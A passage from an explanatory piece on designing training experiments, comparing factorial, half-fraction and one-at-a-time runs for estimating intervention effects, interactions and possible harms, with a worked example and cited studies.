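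That figure fits many explanations. B might remove 18 points alone but lose 6 of them to its overlap with D, as in the invented case, so dropping D would lower the rate from 19 to 17 percent. Or B might remove 12 points and D another 4, with no overlap, so dropping D would raise the rate to 23 percent.

### Matching the runs to the aim

Before publishing an estimate, the team has to decide which effect to report. If readers will add B to an otherwise ordinary model, the relevant figure is −18 points. The most precise way to measure it with 16 runs is to train eight baselines and eight models with B, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points. Testing all five interventions one at a time gives a standard error of 2.45 points. The half fraction can estimate the effect of B alone only by subtracting B's interactions with the other four, which raises the standard error to about 3.4 points.

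The half fraction's average effect of −15 points may be more useful to readers who will use B alongside other interventions, provided the team describes it as an average. Walwyn and colleagues endorse reporting rules that also apply here. Researchers should state why they chose a factorial design, whether they thought an interaction was plausible and which comparisons were the main ones. They should also publish the interaction with its precision. A reader who sees an interaction of +3 ± 1.5 next to D's average effect of −1 can work out that D may be harmful when combined with B, even if the team did not notice.

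A team that wants a recipe should use its runs to settle the decisions that are still open. If it has already decided to use B, it can leave B on in all 16 runs and test every combination of A, C, D and E. This measures D's effect when B is on with a standard error of 1.5 points, and the chosen recipe would have an average rate of about 17.4 percent, which is better than under any plan in the table. If the team hasn't decided anything yet, the half fraction or the two-stage plan is safer.

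Starting from single interventions is riskier when some of them work only in combination. *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2021) tested 75 combinations of incentives, text reminders and local ambassadors to raise vaccination rates in India. Incentives and reminders were selected when combined with ambassadors whom villagers had named as good at spreading information, but neither they nor these ambassadors were selected on their own. The best combination raised the number of vaccinations by 44 percent. Banerjee and colleagues lowered their estimate for the best combination to allow for luck. They also merged versions that differed only in dose and had similar effects, which left fewer candidates and so less chance that one would come out on top by luck.

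The recipe with the lowest estimated rate isn't always the best one to adopt. *FACTORS* (Kim, Jeong and Oh, 2025) proposes choosing training settings by a score that combines main effects and two-way interactions, minus penalties for uncertainty and cost. With penalties like these, a team would leave out E, which takes effort and appears to do nothing. It might also leave out A, since a benefit of about 2 points is hard to distinguish from zero. A team with compute for a few more runs after the half fraction could train A, B and C four times with D and four times without it. Combined with the earlier runs, these would lower the standard error for D's effect alongside B from 2.1 to 1.5 points.

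A check that no intervention does harm has to be run in the setting where the model will be deployed. One-at-a-time tests from the baseline would miss the harm from D, which appears only when B is present. If the team has already decided to include B, the 16 combinations with B always on are again a good design. If B needs checking too, the team can remove each intervention from the full recipe in turn, at the lower precision of 2.45 points.

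In such a small experiment, failing to find a significant harm is weak evidence of safety. The team should decide in advance how much harm it could tolerate, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. With a standard error of 1.5 points, the one-sided 95 percent upper limit is 2.5 points above the estimate. For D, the expected estimate is +2, which would put the limit at 4.5 points, so the team could typically rule out harm of more than 5 points but not harm of 3. The team would need nearly 80 runs to detect D's actual 2-point harm nine times out of ten.
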